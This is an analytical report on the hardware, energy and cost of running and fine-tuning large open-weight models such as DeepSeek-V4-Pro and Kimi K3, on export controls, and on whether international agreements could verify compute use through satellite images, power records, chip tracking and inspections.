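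Older chips also use more energy for the same work, though the gap is smaller for reading memory than for arithmetic. At rated power, an H100 or A100 uses about 0.21 joules to read a gigabyte from memory, a V100 uses 0.33, and an RTX 3090 uses 0.37. Reading the weights of a 70B model at 4 bits therefore takes about 7 joules per token on an H100 or A100 and 12 to 13 on a V100 or RTX 3090. At 13 joules each, a million tokens would use 3.6 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 50 cents of electricity, which is a small cost for one user. For the arithmetic in prefill, an A100 uses about four times as much energy per FLOP as an H100, and a V100 uses about seven times as much.

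Software support may be the bigger obstacle. In 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, the software that programs its chips. The V100 also lacks bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which many developers release their models. Engineers now focus on the newest hardware. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for K3's expert layers that uses Blackwell's instruction for 4-bit weights, so it cannot run on an A100. It was 13% faster on average than a version modelled on the serving program SGLang. The test timed a single layer on artificial inputs, so a complete service would gain less.

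### DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei Ascend

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend SuperNodes, which are large groups of linked chips, was "fully adapted" to run the model, the South China Morning Post reported. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* lists three generations of chip, the A2, A3 and 950. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names three other Chinese chip makers that had the model working on release day.

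Huawei's claim covers inference, but some reports go much further and treat it as the end of China's dependence on foreign chips. Gizchina points out that DeepSeek did not say which processors it trained V4 on, and the South China Morning Post noted that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

DeepSeek's own paper gives some support for the narrower claim. The company tested its method of overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and reports that ordinary inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as without the method, and some urgent work up to 1.96 times as fast. These figures do not compare Ascend chips with Nvidia ones, and DeepSeek published the code only for Nvidia's CUDA. Architects' Tech Alliance claims that the Ascend 950PR is up to 2.87 times as fast as the H20, but does not give enough detail to check the figure.

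DeepSeek's prices suggest that supply was a problem. It launched V4-Pro at up to 12 times the price of the smaller V4-Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and predicted that the price would fall sharply once Ascend 950 SuperNodes shipped in large numbers. Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters, reported that DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent a month later. DeepSeek did not confirm that Huawei's chips were the reason.

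### A trillion parameters in Optane memory

Optane was a type of memory that Intel sold until it closed the business in 2022. Some modules fit into a server's memory slots and hold more per dollar than ordinary memory, but are slower to read. Hobbyists have reportedly run Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model with a trillion parameters, on a machine with one gaming card and 768 GB of Optane.

Six 128 GB modules together read about 40 GB per second. K2.5 has about 32 billion active parameters, which means reading 16 GB per token at 4 bits, so the modules alone would allow at most about 2.5 tokens per second. Keeping attention on the graphics card and the most used experts in ordinary memory would raise this somewhat. A long prompt would still take hours, as on the Xeon workstation. A machine like this can answer short questions with a very large model without any chip that needs a licence, but it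 is not much use for agents.

### One user

Export controls hardly limit a single user. Four DGX Sparks or a pair of Macs can run a model of 700 to 800 billion parameters, and larger models only need more of these machines. Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each could hold 6block's 873 GB version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If they reached 43% of their speed limit, as two older Macs did on Kimi K2 Thinking, they would generate about 21 tokens per second. Four would hold Kimi K3 and might generate 13 tokens per second.

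Old accelerators are cheaper but less convenient. Sixteen used V100s together have 512 GB of memory, enough for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, and would cost $8,000 to $16,000, not including the servers to hold them. They would draw almost 5 kilowatts, and the owner would have to keep old software working.

### A fleet of agents

The controls matter most for large fleets, because a busy server needs arithmetic as well as memory. In Nvidia's test results, an H200 served 1.4 agents running V4-Pro and a GB300 served 57.5. The November limit of 12 million TPP equals 758 H200s or about 200 GB300s. A Chinese company renting from a data centre abroad could therefore run about 1,100 agents on H200s without triggering that rule, or 11,500 on GB300s. The tenfold difference comes from the GB300's larger memory, faster links and newer software, none of which TPP measures. Running 30,000 agents on H200s would take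 28 times the limit.

China's supply of chips depends on the Chinese government as well as the US government. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could serve about 840,000 agents, and a company with 10,000 of them could serve 14,000 agents. Ascend chips can also run V4, but no published test shows how many agents each chip can serve.

### LoRA tuning

LoRA suits older chips well because it computes in 16 bits, so the chips don't need 8-bit arithmetic. Training adapters on V4-Pro's 4-bit weights takes 16 A100s or 16 H100s, because both chips have 80 GB of memory. Training on 100 million tokens, again assuming 30% of full speed, would take about 59 A100-hours, or under four hours on 16 chips, and cost roughly $80 at Beam's price.

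Smaller jobs can run on hardware that never needed an export licence. LoRA on a 7B model with the same number of tokens would take about 21 hours on one V100 or 18 on an RTX 3090. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* reports that Huawei also provides a complete example of fine-tuning V4 on its A3 SuperNode, though without speeds.

### Large reinforcement learning runs

A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's needs a cluster, but not one built from the newest chips. R1's run took 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. On A100s it would take 1.6 to 3.2 times as long, depending on whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed limited its speed. That is 240,000 to 470,000 chip-hours, or about three to five weeks on 512 A100s. The lower end is more plausible for the stage in which the model writes its attempts, since R1 probably used only a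 few percent of its chips' arithmetic speed. An H20 might do that stage about as fast as an H800.

The 12 million TPP limit would not stop such a run either. It caps how much computing power a company can use at once, but not for how long. On 758 H800s, R1's training would take eight days, while pre-training DeepSeek-V3 would take about five months. Gaming cards and desktops are poorly suited to this work. Full fine-tuning of V4-Pro needs at least 12.8 TB of memory, or more than 530 RTX 3090s.

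## Which of these workloads a verifier could detect

A limit on chips or computation works only if a verifier, such as a national regulator, a foreign government or an international inspectorate, can check that people keep to it. The verifier could look for buildings and cooling equipment, study electricity and sales records, inspect sites, or talk to the people who build and run them. Most research on these methods concerns sites with thousands of chips, but many of the workloads priced above need fewer than twenty.

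### The workloads in chips, power and money

To compare the workloads, the table converts chips to H100-equivalents by total processing performance (TPP), so a GB300 counts as 3.8 H100s. The fleets run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with slow agents at the low end of each range and fast ones at the high end.

| Workload | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, GLM-5.2 | 4 DGX Sparks | 0.5 | 1 kW | $25,000 |
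| One user, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 H200s | 8 | 10 kW | $300,000 |
| LoRA on V4-Pro, 100 million tokens | 16 H100s for about an hour | 16 | 20 kW | $500,000 |
| One 72-GPU rack | 72 GB300s | 270 | 140 kW | $3.7 million |
| 1,000 agents | 24–160 GB300s | 90–600 | 50–320 kW | $1.2–8.3 million |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | 512 H800s for 12 days | 512 | 650 kW | $17 million |
| 30,000 agents | 528–4,752 GB300s | 2,000–18,000 | 1.1–9.5 MW | $27–250 million |

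All the power figures are estimates and cover only the servers and their network. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that cooling and electrical losses add another 20% to 40% at peak. The costs from the rack downwards use the same source's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking. Buildings, land and power connections add $12 billion per gigawatt. Renting is far cheaper for short jobs, and the LoRA job would cost about $70.

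The conversion to H100-equivalents depends on the number format. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes a GB300 worth about 2.5 H100s and the rack worth 180 instead of 270.

The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its capacity was about 946 MW in September 2026. If it held only GB200s, it would have around 450,000, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. The R1-scale run would use less than a thousandth of Colossus 2's power, and the fleet of 30,000 agents would use between a thousandth and a hundredth. The four desktop machines draw less power than an electric kettle.

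### Satellite images and electricity records

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then estimates the site's power from the type, number and size of the cooling units. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power.

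On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The method also works abroad. In November, Epoch AI used it to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which would be roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents.

The most specific figure for the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. It comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how international AI agreements could be enforced. The study's main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

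The cooling equipment needed at each size fits this result. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW site needs a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a building stands out. A 1 MW site uses the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and the cooling at a 0.1 MW site looks like ordinary air conditioning.

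Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency might find smaller sites. The figure could also be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a picture of one is easier than finding one among all the buildings in a country. The success rate above 10 MW does not measure how many ordinary buildings the program would wrongly flag.

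Researchers who search for sites using public images focus on larger ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear visual signs. Epoch AI warns that it can miss sites below 100 MW, which together could have a lot of computing capacity.

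Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that overhead images reveal little about the number and type of chips inside a building or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that nobody can see chips from above, but argues that images are good enough to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. In its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, official announcements did not always match the visible construction. Epoch AI's results support the claim about capacity, at least for the largest sites. But no image can show whether the chips are training a model or running agents.

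Electricity records have a similar lower limit. A 10 MW data centre draws power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is few enough to check one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, but millions of customers have loads of that size. Even large steady loads need a closer look, because cryptocurrency mines produce them too. The American government has counted 137 such mines in the United States. The verifier also needs the utilities to cooperate, whereas it can buy satellite images without anyone's permission.

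Heat and electricity signals depend on a site's power draw, so the same computing capacity is harder to detect with more efficient chips. Ten megawatts runs about 10,000 H100s or about 5,000 GB300s, but the GB300s have the combined computing speed of 19,000 H100s. A site with GB300s can therefore have almost twice the computing capacity of an H100 site before these signals reveal it.

### Sales records, inspections and people

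Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which are hard to find, because chips come through a narrow supply chain and several smaller sites may soon be able to train a model together. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these few companies could record each new chip and follow it to its destination, whatever the size of the site.

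Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could identify the owners of most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. Some of those were probably smuggled. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty discussed above, believes that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even when a verifier knows who owns a chip, it still has to find out where the chip is.

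Inspection solves that problem once a site is on the list. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. Chips that prove their location remotely would first need better protection against tampering. They also suggest limiting the network speed between groups of chips, so that a site can still run models for users but cannot efficiently take part in a large training run.

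Whistleblowers and interviews can expose sites that do not appear in any record, because even a secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and suppliers. But a small site needs fewer of them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to leave fewer traces.

The appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), rates verification methods for clusters from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to a single one. It rates satellite images as very useful at 10,000 and above and somewhat useful at 1,000. Inspections remain very useful down to 100. For checking on other countries, it rates mandatory reporting, sales records and whistleblowers as very useful down to 16. No method gets a rating for a single chip. These ratings are expert judgements, and no government has tried the whole system.

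The next table converts these lower limits into the number of agents running V4-Pro on GB300s at a single site, assuming 6.3 to 57.5 agents per GPU, as before.

| Signal | Smallest site | GB300s at that size | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists uses them | 50 MW | 25,000 | 160,000–1.4 million |
| Satellite images at their best, or electricity records | 10 MW | 5,000 | 32,000–290,000 |
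| Inspections | 100 H100-equivalents | 26 | 170–1,500 |
| Reporting, sales records and whistleblowers | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 8 | 1–460 |

The last row starts at one agent because V4-Pro's smallest practical GB300 set-up is a group of eight, which already counts as about 30 H100-equivalents. A fleet of 30,000 fast agents, like the one Anthropic reportedly runs, would come close to the 10 MW line. The same number of slow agents would use a tenth as much power. OpenAI's evaluation with about 1,200 agents would need less than 0.4 MW on the same assumptions. To find a fleet of that size, a verifier would need records, inspectors or informants.

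These figures also assume the whole fleet is in one place. Agents working on separate tasks do not need to exchange data, and cloud companies already spread their customers over many sites. For rented chips, the cloud company's records are therefore a better source than any physical signal.

### Limits in numbers of chips

Three proposals for international agreements limit the computing speed of a site or cluster. The table converts these limits to H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each. The figures for *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals.

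| Proposal | Limit in H100-equivalents | Above the limit | Agents on GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 16 | Monitoring | One server |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 | Licence | 170–1,500 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 | Licence | 1,700–15,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | Ban | 17,000–150,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 100,000 | Ban | 170,000–1.5 million |

MIRI's limit is by far the lowest. Scher and colleagues define a covered cluster as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, if the chips share a building, work together or have a network link faster than 25 gigabits per second. Owners would have to keep such clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and therefore exempt, but three in one building would be covered, as would a single GB200 rack.

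The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Running at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach its 10^24 limit on training. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a household would need roughly 50 to 160 ordinary PCs to match 16 H100s.

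A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues say clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult. Even so, they say the limit may have to fall to 8. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called that figure clearly safe, according to a footnote in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, an online version of the draft.

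Their timetable for registering clusters follows the same pattern. Governments would register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. Registering clusters of 16 would take until the second year, and governments would never register single chips. The draft's 120-day deadline for declaring all covered clusters therefore looks too short for the smallest.

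### Memory that H100-equivalents leave out

H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, so they understate the capability of machines that suit a single user. The table compares several such machines with an H100 on three measures.

| Machine | By arithmetic | By memory | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DGX Sparks | 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 Mac Studios, 512 GB each | Below 1.2 | 26 | 1.4 |
| 8 H20s | 1.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
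| 8 H200s | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 8 B300s | About 30 | 29 | 19 |

Four DGX Sparks count as half an H100, yet they run GLM-5.2, which would need at least six H100s just to hold its weights. The four Macs count as about one H100 and could hold Kimi K3.

The undercount matters less for MIRI's draft, which aims to stop large training runs. Those runs depend mainly on arithmetic, so Scher and colleagues argue that memory matters less than speed. The undercount is more serious for reinforcement learning, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

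A revised text of the draft adds a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in sixteen H100s. Fourteen H20s would exceed it, as would the four Macs if the verifier treated them as AI chips. The draft's definition includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, but it leaves the details to an unwritten annex. The four Sparks and the eight H200s would stay below both limits, so one person could still run GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro without monitoring.

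### Whether small-scale use can be verified

Supporters of strict agreements concede that such agreements cannot control small-scale use. Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that it is not feasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Their concession is especially credible because MIRI has a strong incentive to present verification as workable.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into finding existing chips, tracking new ones and checking what monitored chips do. As the limit falls, finding existing chips fails first. The other two tasks become more expensive but remain possible, because the verifier already knows which chips to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but they do not rule out that a government could hide sites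 of 10,000 to 100,000.

The most systematic study of the whole problem deliberately assumes bad conditions. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), make four pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, so rules must cover small data centres too.
2. Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve.
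3. Intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work.
4. Treaties may have to cover even that secret work, so inspections must not expose it.

Under these assumptions they find that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. States would need to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a shared facility that both sides trust to check declared work. Satellites and intelligence would give only a rough picture of another country's computing. The plan depends on the other country's cooperation and covers data centres, not desktop machines in offices and homes.

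Chip limits could still restrict workloads that need many chips, such as running fleets of agents. Sixteen H200s would serve about 22 agents running V4-Pro, and the newest chips within MIRI's limit might serve up to about 200. Anyone who wanted to run thousands would have to use a monitored site.

A verifier could also detect large post-training jobs. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would take more than a year on sixteen H800s. But Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, at the speed they assume, would reach the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in only 73 days. Reinforcement learning rarely reaches that speed, but supervised fine-tuning can come closer.

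Pre-training a base model takes the most compute. At 30% of full speed, V4-Pro's pre-training would take about 37 days on 10,000 H100s and about 64 years on sixteen. A single site that could train such a model in about a month would be just large enough for satellites to detect. The first of Harack and colleagues' assumptions is the weak point. Scher and Thiergart think that sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, and each site would be below the 10 MW threshold. Chip tracking would still apply to these sites.

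MIRI argues that such limits can work without every country joining, because a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter violations elsewhere. This is plausible for new chips because their supply chain is concentrated. That concentration helps much less with the roughly one million chips that nobody can account for, which could supply many small sites even if nobody gathered them in a large one.

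The disagreement therefore depends largely on which harm an agreement is meant to prevent. If the concern is a model more powerful than any that exists, a verifier has a reasonable chance of finding the large training run needed to build it. But if the concern is what someone might do with V4-Pro or Kimi K3 after an hour of fine-tuning, that job needs at most sixteen H100s, costs less than $100 in chip rental and crosses none of the proposed limits. A cloud company might notice it in its own records, but none of the signals would reliably reveal it on privately owned chips.

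## How the requirements have changed since 2023

Running the best available open-weight model takes about 47 times as much memory as it did in early 2023. But the memory needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, so a gaming graphics card can now run models that outperform the best open model of 2023.

### The best open model of the day

The table lists leading open models by release date. Sizes for models up to Kimi K2 assume exactly 4 bits per parameter, while the last two are roughly the sizes of the released files, which mostly use 4 bits. The V4-Pro files are about 870 GB, in line with 6block's conversion and below the 960 GB in vLLM's guide. The last column shows how much data a chip must read from memory per token at 4 bits.

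| Released | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for weights | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 65 billion | 33 GB | 33 GB |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 203 GB | 203 GB |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 336 GB | 18.5 GB |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | 16 GB |
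| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 870 GB | 24.5 GB |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 52 GB |

Memory requirements rose 47-fold in 41 months, or about threefold a year. The increase is about 18-fold if counted from BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that had 176 billion parameters but was weaker than LLaMA. The figure also depends on how developers store the weights. Meta released LLaMA 65B at 16 bits, which takes 130 GB, so the files that people download have grown only 12-fold.

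Model size grew in jumps. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, every model DeepSeek released between V3 and V4 kept V3's design and size. V4-Pro then more than doubled that size and passed the previous largest open model, Kimi K2.6, which had 1.1 trillion parameters.

The amount of memory a chip reads per token has grown much less than the amount needed to hold a model, because developers switched from dense models to mixtures of experts. Llama 3.1 405B was the hardest of the six models to run quickly. On a chip that reads 1.2 TB per second, like Apple's M5 Ultra, it could generate at most 6 tokens per second, compared with 37 for LLaMA 65B and 23 for Kimi K3 if the chip had enough memory to hold it. Compared with 2023, a user mainly needs more memory, and it has to be only slightly faster.

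No developer appears to have released a larger open model since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and Nvidia describes it as needing "data-center-scale accelerated compute". Amazon's Ergo is smaller, and its 4-bit version takes 626 GB, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* puts the minimum hardware for that version at four GB300 GPUs, half as many as an ordinary server has. Five months is too short to show that growth has stopped.

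### What an individual can buy

Consumer hardware has not kept up. The prices below are approximate launch prices, except in the last row, which gives the price in late 2026. The last column shows how much of the leading open model at the time (listed in the table above) each machine could hold.

| Date | Machine | Memory | Price | Price per GB | Share of leading open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
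| 2022 | RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB | $1,600 | $67 | 73% (LLaMA 65B) |
| 2023 | Mac Studio, M2 Ultra | 192 GB | $5,600 | $29 | All (LLaMA 65B) |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | $2,000 | $63 | 10% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| 2025 | Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | $9,500 | $19 | All (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Late 2026 | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | $9,500 | $37 | 16% (Kimi K3) |

Gaming cards gained only 8 GB of memory in more than two years, and laptops gained none. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, notes that the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, although its memory bandwidth rose from 400 to 614 GB per second.

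Desktop machines improved until the memory shortage. A gigabyte of Mac memory cost about a third less in 2025 than in 2023, but by late 2026 it cost twice as much as in 2025. In 2023, two RTX 4090s could hold LLaMA 65B at 4 bits and cost about $3,200 together. Kimi K3 needs at least seven 256 GB Macs, which cost about $66,500 in total. Even a 512 GB version of the new Mac would hold only a third of the model.

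Renting has not closed the gap either. DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 an hour for an H800 when it estimated the cost of training V3 in late 2024. Two years later, Together AI charges $3.99 an hour for an H100 on demand, or about 5 cents an hour per gigabyte of memory. Its newer B300s cost about 4 cents per gigabyte, so memory is only slightly cheaper to rent on the newer chips. Prices also differ so much between cloud companies that these few figures are not enough to establish a trend. The amount of memory a user has to rent has changed more. LLaMA 65B needs one GPU with 48 GB, which rents for about $1 an hour, while a server that holds Kimi K3 rents for about $92 an hour.

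### Matching an older model with a smaller one

Users who only want the ability that a leading model had a year ago now need less memory. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests with 284 billion parameters, compared with V3.2's 671 billion. At 4 bits, V4-Flash needs roughly half as much memory.

DeepSeek achieved this partly by training V4-Flash on more text. It used 32 trillion tokens, more than twice the 14.8 trillion it used for V3, which has the same design as V3.2. Pre-training V4-Flash still took less computation, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for V3, because V4-Flash activates only 13 billion parameters per token.

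Larger models still have some advantages. DeepSeek says V4-Flash does worse than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge because it is smaller, and also does worse on the hardest agent tasks. It reasons about as well as V4-Pro if it can think for longer, but the extra computation for each answer offsets part of the saving in memory.

A more recent pair of models, Kimi K3 and V4.1-Flash, shows the same pattern. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek updated in October, has 552 billion parameters in its main network, about a fifth as many as K3. The next table compares their scores. Moonshot AI published the K3 scores in July, except the one for long coding tasks, which it published later with K3.1 Pro. The V4.1-Flash scores come from a table that ITHome reproduced in November.

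| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 77.0 |
| Moonshot AI's own coding test | 72.9 | 76.1 |
| Moonshot AI's own test of long coding tasks | 55.95 | 51.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| Hard expert questions (HLE), without tools | 43.5 | 42.6 |
| Hard expert questions (HLE), with tools | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| Questions about office documents (OfficeQA Pro) | 63.3 | 62.4 |
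| Reading charts (CharXiv), without tools | 84.8 | 77.0 |

Within about three months, V4.1-Flash, which needs roughly 300 GB at 4 bits, had matched a model that needs 1,560 GB on most of these tests. Moonshot AI has no reason to overstate a competitor's results, so this one is more credible. But V4.1-Flash is behind on long coding tasks and charts, and its biggest lead is on a public test that developers can train for. Differences in the software around the models may also account for a few points.

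Amazon makes a similar claim for Ergo. Mint reports that Ergo, before post-training, predicted unseen code slightly better than K3.1 Pro, and that its 4-bit file was 60% smaller. Post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting raw text, so the comparison is biased towards Ergo if Amazon tested the released version of K3.1 Pro. In Amazon's results, K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on three of the coding benchmarks.

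### Ability per gigabyte on a laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* looks for the best open model that a top MacBook Pro could run at each date at 5 tokens per second or faster. It uses scores from one version of Artificial Analysis's index. The table shows some of its results, including its top picks for May 2024 and October 2025.

| Date | Model | File size | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
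| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 40 GB | 10 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 63 GB | 33 |
| May 2026 | Gemma 4 26B | 14 GB | 31 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB | 46 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, experts at about 2 bits | 81 GB | 47 |

The article concludes that the laptop's "intelligence" doubled every 10.7 months. This is not very meaningful, because a score of 20 on such an index does not mean twice the ability of a score of 10. The memory needed for a similar score is a better measure. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, and nine months later Gemma 4 came within two points of its score using less than a quarter of the memory.

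The scores are for the original models running on a company's servers, and the article estimates that a 4-bit copy of a dense model loses one to three points. V4-Flash probably loses more because its experts are stored at about 2 bits, so Qwen3.6 27B is probably the better model on such a laptop. It would also run on a 24 GB gaming card.

Training models to reason before they answer contributed at least as much to the jump in 2025 as mixtures of experts, which the article credits. Epoch AI's August 2025 data, based on an older version of the same index, includes two Alibaba models with 33 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 26, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, from March 2025, scored 48. The article omits QwQ-32B, and the model it uses for March 2025 has a lower score than the one it uses for the previous October.

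Smaller models are also faster. *The LLM Time Machine*, a personal website, compares the best local models of September 2024 and April 2026, which have 72 billion and 27 billion parameters respectively. On the same M5 Max laptop, the older model runs at 8 tokens per second and the newer one at 22, in line with the drop in data that the chip reads for each token. The newer model also scores higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with 86 compared to 71.

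### How long frontier ability takes to reach one gaming card

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models, open or closed, from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate uses several tests, including the GPQA science questions, on which OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024 and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% seven months later. EXAONE would take 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on the card only after quantization.

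The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on the same questions, and ten months later Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33%. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If that figure is right, Phi-3 Medium matched GPT-4 on this test with less than a hundredth of the memory. Few users would have considered Phi-3 Medium as good as GPT-4 in general.

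Epoch AI similarly notes that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its list of work on open-weight models, which runs to late October 2026, includes no update to the estimate. The scores above allow a rough check. Qwen3.6 27B scored 86 on MMLU-Pro in April 2026, the same score that Epoch AI gives for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025. That is a lag of 13 months, but the leading models of 2025 scored so close together on this test that a one-point difference could change the lag by several months.

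Edge0 (2026) claims that its open 145-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop at more than 80 tokens per second, using at most 29 GB of memory. The model's experts share most of their weights, which makes them smaller. But the company also says that about 40 GB of experts stay in system memory and 48 GB of vocabulary data stay on disk, so the 29 GB seems to cover only part of what the laptop needs. All these figures are the company's own measurements.

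Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that one 32 GB RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 takes about 370 GB at 4 bits, so memory use would have to fall twelvefold. It fell from 63 GB to 14 GB in nine months, and if that rate continued, it would fall twentyfold in 18 months, so the forecast is not far-fetched. However, the forecast extrapolates from models that match on average test scores. A model with a twelfth of the parameters can store far fewer facts, and would probably need to search for many that GLM-5.2 has stored.

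### What the same ability costs by the token

Prices at hosting companies have followed both trends. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI and finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than 10 times between April 2023 and March 2025. These prices depend on competition as well as hardware, so they do not measure how much less computation a model needs.

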